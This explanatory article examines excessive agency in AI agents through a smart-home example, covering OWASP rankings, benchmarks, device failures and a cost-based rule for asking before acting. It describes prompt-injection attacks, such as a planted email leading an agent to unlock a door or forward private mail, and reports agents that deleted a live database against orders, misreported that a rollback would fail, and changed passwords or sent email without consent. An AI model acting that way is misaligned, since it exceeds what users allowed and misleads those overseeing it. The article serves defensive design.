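# Excessive agency in AI systems: how much autonomy to grant when mistakes are costly

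## What is excessive agency in an AI system?

An AI system that can take actions has excessive agency when it can do more than its task requires, with too few checks, so that an error or a manipulated input can cause a damaging action. The term comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, and others have since adopted it. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Android Developers' guidance for people who write phone apps, attributes the problem to the overly broad and loosely controlled scope of a model's actions, not to its ability to act.

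The systems at issue are agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that sets a thermostat or unlocks a door. Some vendors call tools extensions, plugins or skills. An agent is usually built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

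Suppose a household's agent is connected to the front-door lock, the burglar alarm and the heating, and also reads the family's email. A resident writes that she will be home at six and would like the house warm, so the agent checks the indoor temperature and turns the heating on at five. It could do this because it had a tool for setting the heating and because the heating company's server accepted the command from its account. An agent's permissions are what connected devices and services will accept from it, whatever it decides to do. The agent also didn't need anyone to approve the change beforehand. Its autonomy is how far it may act without a person deciding or approving. Few residents would want to approve a weekday heating change, but many would want to approve unlocking the front door.

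### A weakness that does not depend on the cause of the error

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets damaging actions happen in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a large language model (LLM). Importantly, the definition applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

Suppose the household's agent unlocks the front door at eight in the morning when nobody is home. The agent may have confabulated, that is, produced a fluent statement with no basis, in this case about a cleaner's appointment that no one had made. It may have misread a resident's note to "unlock at eight", which meant the evening. Or it may have followed an instruction to open the door in an email that claimed to come from a courier. Each case would require a different fix to the model. In all three, the agent could open the door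 because it had an unlock tool, the lock accepted its command, and no person had to approve it.

Excessive agency therefore usually makes an accident worse rather than starting it. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram from OWASP's 2026 edition that arranges ten risks in rings, with the ways into a system on the outside and the harms at the centre. Excessive agency is between them, among the amplifiers. Its outline is dashed because it can also be a way in, for instance when an attacker has already compromised one of the tools.

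The courier's email is an example of prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads is treated by the agent as an instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines the term more broadly, as any input, even a legitimate user's, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. OWASP calls it indirect injection when the text arrives inside material such as an email. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at Sectigo, told the software-security firm ReversingLabs that the problem persists because instructions and data reach a language model through one channel, the context window, which holds all the text the model is working from. Database programmers can keep commands and data apart with parameterised queries, but language models have no equivalent, so each defence lowers the probability of a successful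 injection without bringing it to zero.

The leads of OWASP's 2026 edition conclude from this that developers should "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model (quoted in Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026).

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

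Functionality is excessive when an agent's tools include functions that its job does not require. In OWASP's leading example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository but chooses an extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, a developer tries a plugin, switches to a better one and forgets to disconnect the first. In a third, an extension meant to run one specific system command fails to block others. In the household example, a heating assistant also has an unlock tool, perhaps because both came in the same smart-home package. The assistant never needs the tool for its work, but a line in an email can lead it to use it. Removing the tool eliminates this risk without affecting the heating.

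Permissions are separate from functions because they are set on the device or service, not in the agent. OWASP describes an extension that only needs to read data but logs in to the database under an identity that can also update, insert and delete it. It also describes one that should fetch a single user's files but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. Now imagine an agent that tells a resident at bedtime whether the burglar alarm is on. Its one tool only reads the alarm's status, so it has no surplus function, but it logs in with the owner's master credentials, which can also disarm the alarm. Anyone or anything that obtains the login, through a bug in the tool or a tampered update, can disarm it too. Removing the tool would end the bedtime report, so the better solution is to give the tool an account at the alarm company that can only read the status.

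An agent may have excessive autonomy even when its tools and permissions are right for its job. An agent that lets guests in needs an unlock tool and permission to use it, but it has too much autonomy if it can unlock the door without any check. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user. Requiring confirmation helps, meaning that a person approves one specific action before it happens, such as unlocking a particular door now for a particular visitor.

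Which actions need human approval is less settled. The 2023 text of the entry, *LLM08*, recommended that a human approve all actions. The 2025 text narrowed this to "high-impact actions". Its examples are deleting documents and posting on social media, but it gives no test for telling a high-impact action from any other. Developers have to supply that test, and the answers will differ for a lock, an alarm and a boiler.

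OWASP's worked example combines all three causes. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but its plugin can also send mail. An attacker writes an email that gets the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. OWASP's remedies, joined with "and/or", are a plugin that can only read mail, a read-only login to the mail service, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. Any one of them would have prevented the attack, which needs a sending function, an account that allows sending and no human approval.

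The same structure explains how an excess can go unnoticed for years. The heating assistant's unlock tool does nothing while the lock rejects the assistant's account, but it starts working if someone expands the account's permissions for an unrelated reason. OWASP also lists measures that limit damage without preventing it, such as a cap on how many actions an agent can take in a given time. A cap helps more against spam than against burglary, because unlocking the door once is enough to let a burglar in.

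Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, rejects much of this approach. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to repair itself, and that restricting its agency makes it less capable and less secure. He added that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew on every run. The first argument only partly applies, because OWASP measures excess against the task, so a repair agent can have repair tools even though a heating assistant doesn't need access to door locks. Unpredictable behaviour is, if anything, a reason to rely on permissions, since a lock that refuses an agent's account does so regardless of the reasoning behind the request. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth made this point in the same article, saying that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic.

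Maccherone has a stronger case against approval steps, which he expects the industry to add in large numbers. If an agent needs a resident's approval to turn on the boiler and the resident is asleep, it will leave the heating off in a frost. Failing to take a needed action is an omission, as distinct from a wrong action, which the agent should not have taken. Tight limits make wrong actions rarer but can make omissions more common.

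### Faults that resemble excessive agency

If a household's agent reports that the front door is locked when it is standing open, it has given a wrong answer. The resident may believe it, go to bed and come to harm, but the agent has taken no action, and narrower permissions would not have helped. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from the tools, credentials and scopes it has been given. OWASP classifies wrong answers as misinformation. Misinformation and excessive agency overlap when software acts on a wrong answer. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), describes this as the point where "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

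Improper output handling is a related but separate problem. OWASP uses the term for software that passes on a model's output without enough scrutiny. Suppose an agent should set the heating to 21.5 degrees but writes 215, and the controller accepts the number. The agent has the right tool and permission for the job, and hardly anyone would want to confirm every thermostat adjustment, but the controller lacks a range check.

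Under OWASP's definition, an AI system can have excessive agency without having aims of its own, working against the household or resisting shutdown, though the word "agency" may also suggest these. An agent that follows every instruction it reads has excessive agency if a stranger can write to it and it can open the door on its own. OWASP keeps a separate list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* names goal hijacking and rogue agents among the risks on that list. Some protections work against both kinds of problem, because a lock that the agent can't open on its own stays shut whether the agent is confused or rogue.

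The line between the two lists is not sharp. Project leads quoted by Help Net Security say a risk moves to the agentic list once the model becomes an actor, with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Read strictly, that would put the household's agent on the agentic list. But the 2026 entry on excessive agency refers readers to that list, as Invicti notes, and a developer of such an agent has reason to consult both.

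### From eighth place to third

OWASP ranks the main risks of language-model applications in a Top 10. Excessive agency was eighth in 2023, sixth in the 2025 edition, and third in August 2026, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. The 2023 entry already defined the risk and listed its root causes in nearly the current wording.

The earlier rankings were based on practitioners' votes. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The new ranking gives the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project leads say a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the votes and the incident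 data differ widely, but too little for one noisy year of data to overturn the practitioners' judgement.

Votes and incidents both pointed to agentic deployments as the place where damage was occurring, Help Net Security reports. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Invicti repeats the claim, but elsewhere in the same article says the same of sensitive information disclosure. It also describes excessive agency's rise as the biggest on the list, although by its own figures excessive agency climbed three places and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) climbed four.

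Agreement between the two measures is meaningful because they measure different things. The vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the record covers failures that reached a public database. Neither measure is neutral. Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises reading his account of the list with both roles in mind. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection hard, so few clean attacks end up in the databases. That may well be true, but the count would look the same if successful injections were rarer than practitioners believe, and the count alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

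A rank is also relative. Excessive agency rose by overtaking supply-chain risks, poisoned data and improper output handling. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, but Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, warned that this didn't mean it had become safer. In his view, everything above it had become more urgent. A developer with limited time can use the ranking to decide which weaknesses to look at first. It doesn't show how often incidents occur, because a list of incidents leaves out all the agents that ran without one, and it doesn't measure the damage in any particular setting. A household deciding whether its agent may unlock the door on its own needs an estimate of how often the agent would open it wrongly and how much harm that would do.

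## What do mistakes with locks, alarms and heating cost?

A wrong action and a failure to act rarely do equal harm. If the agent unlocks the front door for a stranger, the family may be robbed or hurt, but if it fails to unlock the door for a carer, an elderly resident may go without her evening medicine. Tighter limits on the agent reduce wrong actions but increase failures to act, so a household needs some idea of both harms before it decides what the agent may do alone. The rough estimates below cover seven common actions and are based on how an ordinary house works, not on burglary or injury statistics.

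| Action | Harm if the agent does it wrongly | Harm if the agent fails to do it | Can anyone undo it? | How soon would anyone notice? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | A resident, guest or carer is stuck outside | Anyone who tries the door can walk in | Yes, with a key or a second command | At once if someone is outside; an open door may go unnoticed all day | Children, guests without a key, people who depend on a carer |
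| Unlock the front door | A stranger can walk in | A resident, carer or paramedic is stuck outside | The bolt, yes; a theft or an assault, no | Perhaps only when someone comes home | Everyone inside, and lodgers or tenants whose belongings are there |
| Arm the burglar alarm | The siren sounds when a guest gets up at night | A break-in sets off no siren | Yes, though neighbours may ignore the next siren | Within seconds for a false siren; after the burglary for an omission | Guests who don't know the code, neighbours, the household |
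| Disarm the burglar alarm | A break-in sets off no siren | The siren sounds when a resident comes in | The setting, yes; the burglary, no | Often only after a loss | People asleep in the house, tenants, owners |
| Turn the heating up | A large bill, or an overheated bedroom | Cold rooms, and burst pipes in a hard frost | The setting, yes; the bill, no | Within hours if someone is awake | Infants and frail people, whoever pays for the fuel |
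| Turn the heating down or off | Cold rooms, and burst pipes in a hard frost | Wasted fuel, or an overheated bedroom | The setting, yes; illness or water damage, no | Within hours in an occupied home, perhaps weeks in an empty one | Infants, frail people, tenants, the neighbours downstairs |
| Silence a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm | People sleep through a fire or a poisonous gas | The noise goes on, and someone may take the battery out | Only while the people inside can still get out | Possibly too late, since carbon monoxide has no smell | Everyone inside, above all infants and people who can't leave unaided |

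Some of these cells describe the same outcome because a lock has only two positions. For example, wrongly locking the door and failing to unlock it both leave someone outside. The household still has to consider these mistakes separately, because removing the agent's unlock tool would prevent every wrong unlocking but would also stop the agent from ever letting the carer in.

Nearly all of the commands are easy to reverse, but the harm they cause often isn't. Locking the door again takes a second but doesn't bring back a stolen laptop, and turning the boiler back on doesn't mend a burst pipe. The amount of harm depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. A resident will probably feel the cold by morning, but in an empty holiday home the first sign may be water coming through the ceiling.

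Disarming the burglar alarm and silencing a smoke alarm are worse than they look on this measure, because each switches off a device that would have alerted someone to trouble. But always refusing to silence a smoke alarm is also risky, because somebody may eventually take down an alarm that goes off over burnt toast every morning.

### The same command in June and in January

The harm from turning off the heating by mistake depends on the temperature outside, who is in the house, and how long the house stays cold before someone acts. Suppose the agent turns the heating off at eleven at night and nobody corrects it until seven. In June, the family sleeps through and saves a little gas. In a January frost, the same command could put a newborn in hospital. The tool call, its values and the permission it requires are the same in both cases.

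The harm from a mistake with the lock varies just as much. Unlocking the door at six for a resident standing on the step with her shopping does almost no harm, even if the agent misjudged which resident it was. Unlocking it at three in the morning while everyone sleeps could do a great deal of harm. Locking it at night usually protects the household, but it could shut out a teenager who is still out without a key.

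Labelling whole devices as safe or dangerous is therefore a mistake. If a developer labelled the thermostat safe and the lock dangerous, the agent could cut the heating in a frost without asking, but would need permission to lock a door that someone had left open. OWASP's advice to seek approval for "high-impact actions" has to apply to an action in its circumstances. That makes the advice harder to follow, because the agent or the software around it needs to know those circumstances, and a wrong reading from an occupancy sensor or an out-of-date calendar can make a dangerous command look harmless.

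The person harmed by a mistake is often not the person who set the agent up. A landlord may choose the system, and a tenant may wake up cold when it fails. A weekend guest has no account or code and may not know that an agent controls the door. An infant can't adjust the thermostat or tell anyone that the room is too hot or cold. An owner who considers only her own losses will give the agent too much autonomy.

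### What happened when real thermostats and locks failed

Two well-documented failures of connected homes came from ordinary software updates, not AI agents. They are still good evidence of how much harm an agent's mistake could do, because a house gets just as cold whatever turns the heating off.

In December 2015 the thermostat maker Nest sent its customers a software update with a bug that stayed hidden for about two weeks. *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (The Register, 2016) identifies the update as firmware version 5.1.3. In January the affected thermostats' batteries ran down and the heating stopped. Nick Bilton, a New York Times writer, had set his thermostat to 70°F (21°C) overnight. His crying baby woke him at four in the morning, and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C), according to his column, which NDTV ran as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves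 Users in the Cold*.

A drop of six degrees Fahrenheit is little more than unpleasant for a healthy family that wakes up, but other owners faced larger risks from the same fault. Bilton points to elderly and ill people, and to homeowners who were away and feared their pipes would freeze. One owner quoted in International Business Times UK's *Nest not working* relied on the thermostat to protect the pipes of a second home 450 miles away. The article also reports that many customers lost hot water.

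The fault was also hard to fix. Some customers had to follow a nine-step procedure, which included taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it by USB cable for 15 minutes, putting it back, and charging it again for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to people who couldn't manage this, but a frail person alone in a cold house at four in the morning would have had to wait for one. Nest's terms of service also required customers to settle disputes through arbitration instead of suing. Consumers therefore carried much of the risk, though a mechanical thermostat was available as an alternative, for about $25 at the hardware shop where another Nest owner looked for a replacement.

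It is unclear how many homes went cold. Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5 per cent of its customers, but it didn't say how many the fault had affected (Fine Homebuilding, 2016). Bilton wrote of an "untold number", while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, counted him among a select few affected. The case shows the harm a heating failure can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

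In August 2017, LockState, a maker of internet-connected door locks, sent its 6000i locks firmware meant for a different model, the 7000i. CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) reports that more than 500 customers lost the use of their locks. The company told Threatpost that about 200 of them were Airbnb customers. LockState could not repair the locks remotely because they could no longer connect to its servers. TechSpot quoted one customer who complained of a 14-to-18-day wait for a replacement.

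Accounts differ on how the locks failed. Threatpost reports that they would no longer lock, which would leave a house open to burglars. International Business Times reports that hosts could no longer open them remotely, which would leave guests locked out. Both accounts may be true, of different doors or of the same door at different times. Physical keys still worked in either case, so a host who lived nearby could let a guest in within the hour. This cheap mechanical fallback reduced the harm more than any later software improvement could have.

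Both updates reached many homes at once, and that matters when deciding which actions to forbid outright. A short trial may miss a serious fault, because a household that tested the new Nest firmware for ten days would have seen nothing wrong. With agents, someone could also cause the failure on purpose. In 2025 security researchers showed that a prompt injection could make a commercial assistant operate devices in a home.

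### How often agents get household tasks wrong

Researchers mainly use simulated homes to measure how often agents make mistakes, because mistakes there harm nobody. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices, including smart locks. For tasks that change the home, the simulator compares the final state of the devices with what the user wanted. It also fails the agent for changing any device it should have left alone, so an agent that warms the bedroom as asked but also unlocks the back door fails the whole task.

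The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 85.2 per cent of tasks when it could inspect the home and act step by step. It succeeded on 94 per cent of simple commands but only 64 per cent of automations, which are standing rules such as "turn on the hall light when someone moves". When it received a full summary of the home and had to answer in one go, its score fell from 95.3 per cent in simple homes to 83.8 per cent in larger, more complex ones.

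A success rate of 94 per cent would be fine for lamps, but if a family used the agent on the front door ten times a day, it would fail about four times a week. Not all of those failures would be dangerous. In the benchmark's error analysis of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest group of errors was missing or malformed output. The simulator rejects invalid commands and leaves the home unchanged, so the result is an omission. In another group, the model acted when it should have asked the user a question, or asked when it should have acted. An agent that acts on an ambiguous request instead of asking is much more likely to open the wrong door than one that sends an invalid command.

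Agents fail more often on requests that involve timing than on plain commands. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 requests, half of which the agent couldn't fulfil and should have declined. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, succeeded on 86 per cent of the feasible explicit commands, but on 60 per cent of requests to do something at a set time and 56 per cent of requests to coordinate two appliances, such as making the dishwasher and washing machine finish at the same time.

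Part of the explanation is that agents learn from error messages. In more than 40 per cent of the successful episodes with explicit commands, the agent's first attempt failed and it then corrected the mistake. For a scheduled command, the simulator, like real home platforms, only confirms that it has registered the schedule. If the command fails hours later, the agent receives no error. Prompting agents to review their own schedules barely helped. They recovered in at most 18.5 per cent of cases for actions tied to another device finishing, and in none for coordinated appliances. When they received immediate notice that a command had failed, they recovered in 55 to 67 per cent of cases.

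Asking an agent to "turn the heating on at five tomorrow morning" is riskier for a household than asking it to "turn the heating on now", even though the words are nearly the same. The agent reports that it has set the schedule, and the resident goes to bed. If the heating then fails to come on during a frost, a baby may be the first to notice.

Two other findings from SimuHome matter more for locks and alarms than for heating. Asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room instead of saying that the kitchen had none. That mistake wastes some electricity, but the same substitution with doors would unlock one that nobody had asked the agent to open. GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average to carry out a feasible explicit command. Such a delay rarely matters for heating, but many burglar alarms allow less time to enter the code, so an agent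 that took 79 seconds to disarm one correctly would still set off the siren.

An agent can also fail by not noticing that something is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,400 descriptions of homes. Half are normal and half contain a problem, such as a door left unlocked while everyone is away, a disabled security system, or smoke. Some descriptions are snapshots of 62 devices at one moment. Others are sequences of events, which a model has to follow over time to notice, for instance, that a tap has been running since breakfast. Among the leading models, those that miss fewer problems tend to raise more false alarms.

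| Model | Problems missed in snapshots | False alarms in snapshots | Problems missed in sequences | False alarms in sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.1% | 5.5% | 51.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.4% | 47.2% | 9.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.0% | 41.8% | 41.0% | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest problems, but only because it flagged most sequences, including 78.2 per cent of the normal ones. GPT-5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about half of the problems.

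False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in a real home than the table suggests, because most of the time nothing is wrong there. If one snapshot in a hundred contained a problem, about eight in nine warnings would be false at GPT-5's rates. If the agent only sends messages, the residents will learn to ignore them. If it acts on its warnings, a false alarm leads to a wrong action, such as locking a door after wrongly classifying the house as empty.

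SmartBench's problem types also include a false smoke alarm or faulty smoke sensor. An agent would have to recognise such a case before silencing an alarm, and mistaking a real fire for burnt toast is far more dangerous than the reverse. Discouragingly, the models are generally weak at explaining what they detect. Even Gemini 3 Pro gave an acceptable explanation for only 74 per cent of the problems in a sample of snapshots.

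These figures need some caution because GPT-5 wrote some of SmartBench's normal scenes, and the problems are artificial edits to normal scenes. Showing the models a few worked examples first also raised most of their scores. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best current agents probably have lower error rates, but these tests don't measure how much lower.

A more basic limitation is that all three benchmarks count errors without weighting them by severity. A front door left open counts the same as a lamp left on, so two agents that both score 94 per cent could do very different amounts of damage if one made its mistakes with lamps and the other with locks. Estimating the expected damage requires the error rate for each action and each direction of error, such as wrongly unlocking a door rather than wrongly locking it, and the published totals don't provide this.

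Passing in a simulator also doesn't guarantee success in a house. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated simulated tests on real smart lights and checked the results with a camera. All 240 trials had passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures. They lasted less than a second, which is harmless for a light. A more worrying result was that after someone switched a television on by other means, the home system kept reporting its old state for well over two minutes. An agent that checks its work by reading the reported state can therefore get an out-of-date answer. A space heater on a smart plug has weaker protection against this than a smart lock. Zhan and colleagues note that smart locks verify their own bolts, while the heater has only its reported state and whatever happens to be monitoring the room.

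### Damage by agents that were allowed in

The simulations don't show what agents do with real accounts they are authorized to use, but an incident from outside the home offers some evidence. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it did, so the loss was smaller than it first seemed. A household shouldn't rely on an agent to say which of its actions can be undone.

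Meta's tests of Hatch, a personal agent for consumers, produced a wider range of mistakes. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays them from reporting by The Information in September 2026. After an employee gave Hatch access to Gmail, it changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website without consent. In other tests it sent an email without permission, moved travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task, revealed a stored password, and directed an employee to place an order on a scam website.

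These mistakes, like those in the home, differ in how hard they are to undo. The employee could presumably reset the password, much as a resident can relock a door. Nobody can unsend an email once someone has read it. When a password is revealed, its owner has to change it without knowing whether anyone has used it, as with a lock whose key has been copied. Only the scam website involved an outsider who stood to gain. In the other cases, Hatch misused access that someone had given it, without an attacker or a stolen login.

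Meta has reportedly responded by adding what it calls a "hard gate", which makes Hatch stop and ask for approval before certain sensitive actions, and a separate vault for items such as password-reset links. Changing a password is an obvious action to gate. Moving travel points between accounts is less obvious, and turning down a thermostat would seem too trivial to include unless whoever wrote the list had considered the effects in winter.

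## How does the cost of a mistake set the limit on acting alone?

A household can decide when its agent should ask before acting by comparing the expected cost of a wrong action with the cost of asking. The result is a consequence-weighted limit, which is a limit on acting alone that tightens as the harm from a wrong action grows. The calculation comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and it needs four numbers:

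- p, the probability that the household wants the action
- G, the gain if the household wants it, compared with doing nothing
- L, the loss if the household doesn't want it
- c, the cost of asking a person, mainly interruption and delay

Assume for now that the person always answers, and always correctly. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise, so its average value is pG − (1 − p)L. Asking loses c every time, but the person approves the action only when the household wants it, so the average value of asking is pG − c.

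Since pG appears in both expressions, it cancels when we compare acting with asking. Acting is better when

(1 − p)L < c

Here 1 − p is the chance that the action is wrong, so the agent may act alone while its error rate is below c/L. If the loss L doubles, the permitted error rate halves.

An agent that can't reach anyone has to choose between acting and doing nothing. Acting is better when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

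p > L / (L + G)

The gain matters again in this case, because doing nothing means giving it up.

### The limits for a door and a boiler

Suppose, for illustration, that asking a resident a question uses 10 cents' worth of their attention. If a wrong heating change costs $2, the agent may change the heating without asking as long as at most 5 per cent of its changes are wrong. If wrongly unlocking the door costs $500, it may unlock the door without asking only if at most 1 in 5,000 unlockings is wrong.

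| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Gain if right (G) | With a person to ask, act alone if the error rate is below | With nobody to ask, act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the heating on a mild evening | $2 | $1 | 5% | 67% |
| Unlock the front door | $500 | $20 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 96% |
| Turn the heating off in a hard frost | $2,000 | $1 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 99.95% |
| Turn the heating on in a hard frost | $2 | $2,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

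The limit for the door is one error in 5,000 because at that rate, acting alone costs as much as asking. At ten unlockings a day, the system would wrongly unlock the door once every 500 days, which costs an average of $1 a day. Asking before each of the ten unlockings also costs $1 a day.

The highest error rate at which the agent may unlock the door without asking rises from 0.02 per cent to almost 4 per cent when nobody can answer. Suppose a carer seems to be at the door, with a 1 per cent chance that it is someone else. Unlocking without asking risks $5 on average (1 per cent of a $500 loss), while a 10-cent question still gets the carer in, so the agent should ask. If the resident is on a plane and can't answer, unlocking is worth $14.80 on average (99 per cent of the $20 gained by letting the carer in, minus the same $5), and leaving the carer outside is worth nothing. *Knowing When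 to Quit* (2026), which is about when a language model should abandon a line of reasoning, also interprets its threshold as the value of the fallback. A person who can answer is a better fallback than a locked door, so the agent needs a stronger reason to act alone when someone is available.

Burglars can exploit this. If the agent is more willing to unlock the door when the residents are out of reach, a burglar will make his request while they are on the plane. The rule can account for this only through the agent's estimate of p. A request that arrives just when nobody can check it is less likely to be genuine, so the agent should lower p.

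The cost of asking also varies. Waking a resident at three in the morning might cost $5 instead of 10 cents, which would raise the limit for the door to 1 per cent. Asking would then cost more than a $2 heating mistake. Asking is better than doing nothing only when p is above c/G, which is half a per cent for the door at the daytime price. In the daytime, then, the agent should leave the door locked when p is below half a per cent, ask when it is between half a per cent and 99.98 per cent, and unlock it without asking when p is higher.

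### Where the rule comes from

The rule for asking is much older than AI agents. In pattern recognition, a machine that sorts inputs such as scanned letters into categories will make many errors if it has to classify every smudge. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a machine that may reject inputs. It should reject an input when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error. The machine should therefore classify the input when (1 − p)L < c, the same condition as before, except that c is now the cost of a rejection instead of a question.

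Chow also analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections, in which a stricter threshold prevents some errors but causes more rejections. He showed how to calculate the error rate from how rejections vary with the threshold. A household could therefore estimate the agent's mistakes from how often it asks as the threshold changes, without checking each unlocking. The estimate would be only as good as the agent's probabilities.

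*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model that later work builds on. The model does not cover what happens to an input after it is rejected. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies Chow's rule as the special case in which the next decision-maker is always right. The household limits above rest on the same assumption.

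*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to software that acts for its user. Horvitz's test system at Microsoft, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. Unlike Chow's machine, which chose between classifying and rejecting, LookOut could also wait, so it needed two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting.

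Horvitz also let the harm from a wrong choice depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the threshold for acting should rise. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, so the threshold should fall. He gave asking one value if the user wanted the service and another if she didn't, because a question about something she doesn't want only interrupts her.

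When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it displayed the relevant week instead of guessing. Similarly, a heating agent that didn't know whether the family would be back tonight or tomorrow could warm the house to 16 degrees instead of 20, but a bolt has no halfway setting. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, because the user could correct or dismiss an appointment before saving it.

Research on learning to defer has since dropped the assumption that the person is always right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a system to choose, case by case, between predicting and passing the case to an expert. Their cost of deferring depends on the case and the expert's prediction. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a simple form of this cost, which adds a fixed cost for consulting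 the expert to a penalty when the expert is wrong. If a resident carelessly approved one in five unwanted unlockings, the agent's limit would move only from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000, but asking would no longer remove the risk.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that jointly chooses which expert to ask and what information to show them, because the same information can correct one expert's mistake and add little for another. For example, a resident at work could judge a request to unlock the door much better with a picture from the doorbell camera, but a neighbour standing outside wouldn't need one.

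### Who decides what a mistake costs?

Someone has to choose a value for L, and a developer who sets a confidence threshold does so implicitly. Horvitz makes this point about thresholds that designers or users set directly. Suppose a developer programs the agent to unlock the door whenever it is at least 99 per cent sure, and to ask otherwise. If a question costs 10 cents, she has set the cost of a wrong unlocking at only $10.

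The $500 in the table isn't well founded either. It might cover a stolen laptop, but not an assault, and the person who chooses the figure may not be the one who bears the loss. The decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure, which matters only when the agent's error rate is near the limit. An agent that is wrong once in a hundred unlockings should ask before acting, regardless of whether a mistake costs $500 or $5,000. Some losses have no sensible price, and a household may prefer to forbid the actions that risk them.

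If nobody chooses L, the model's behaviour implies one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) explains that a model behaves as though missed emergencies were very costly if it sends patients to hospital even when it thinks an emergency is unlikely. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured these implied costs in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which costs for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals best explained the decisions.

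The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, chose fairly consistently. But they were poor at describing the costs their decisions implied, and they didn't reliably adopt different costs when the prompt specified them. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent's description of how it weighs a burglary, and telling it to treat a wrong unlocking as a $500 loss may not work.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a simpler test. Models could answer a question or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points. The rule for acting when nobody can be reached applies here with G equal to 1, so at the highest penalty a model should answer only when it is at least 99 per cent sure. But the models almost never declined, whatever the penalty,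 and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

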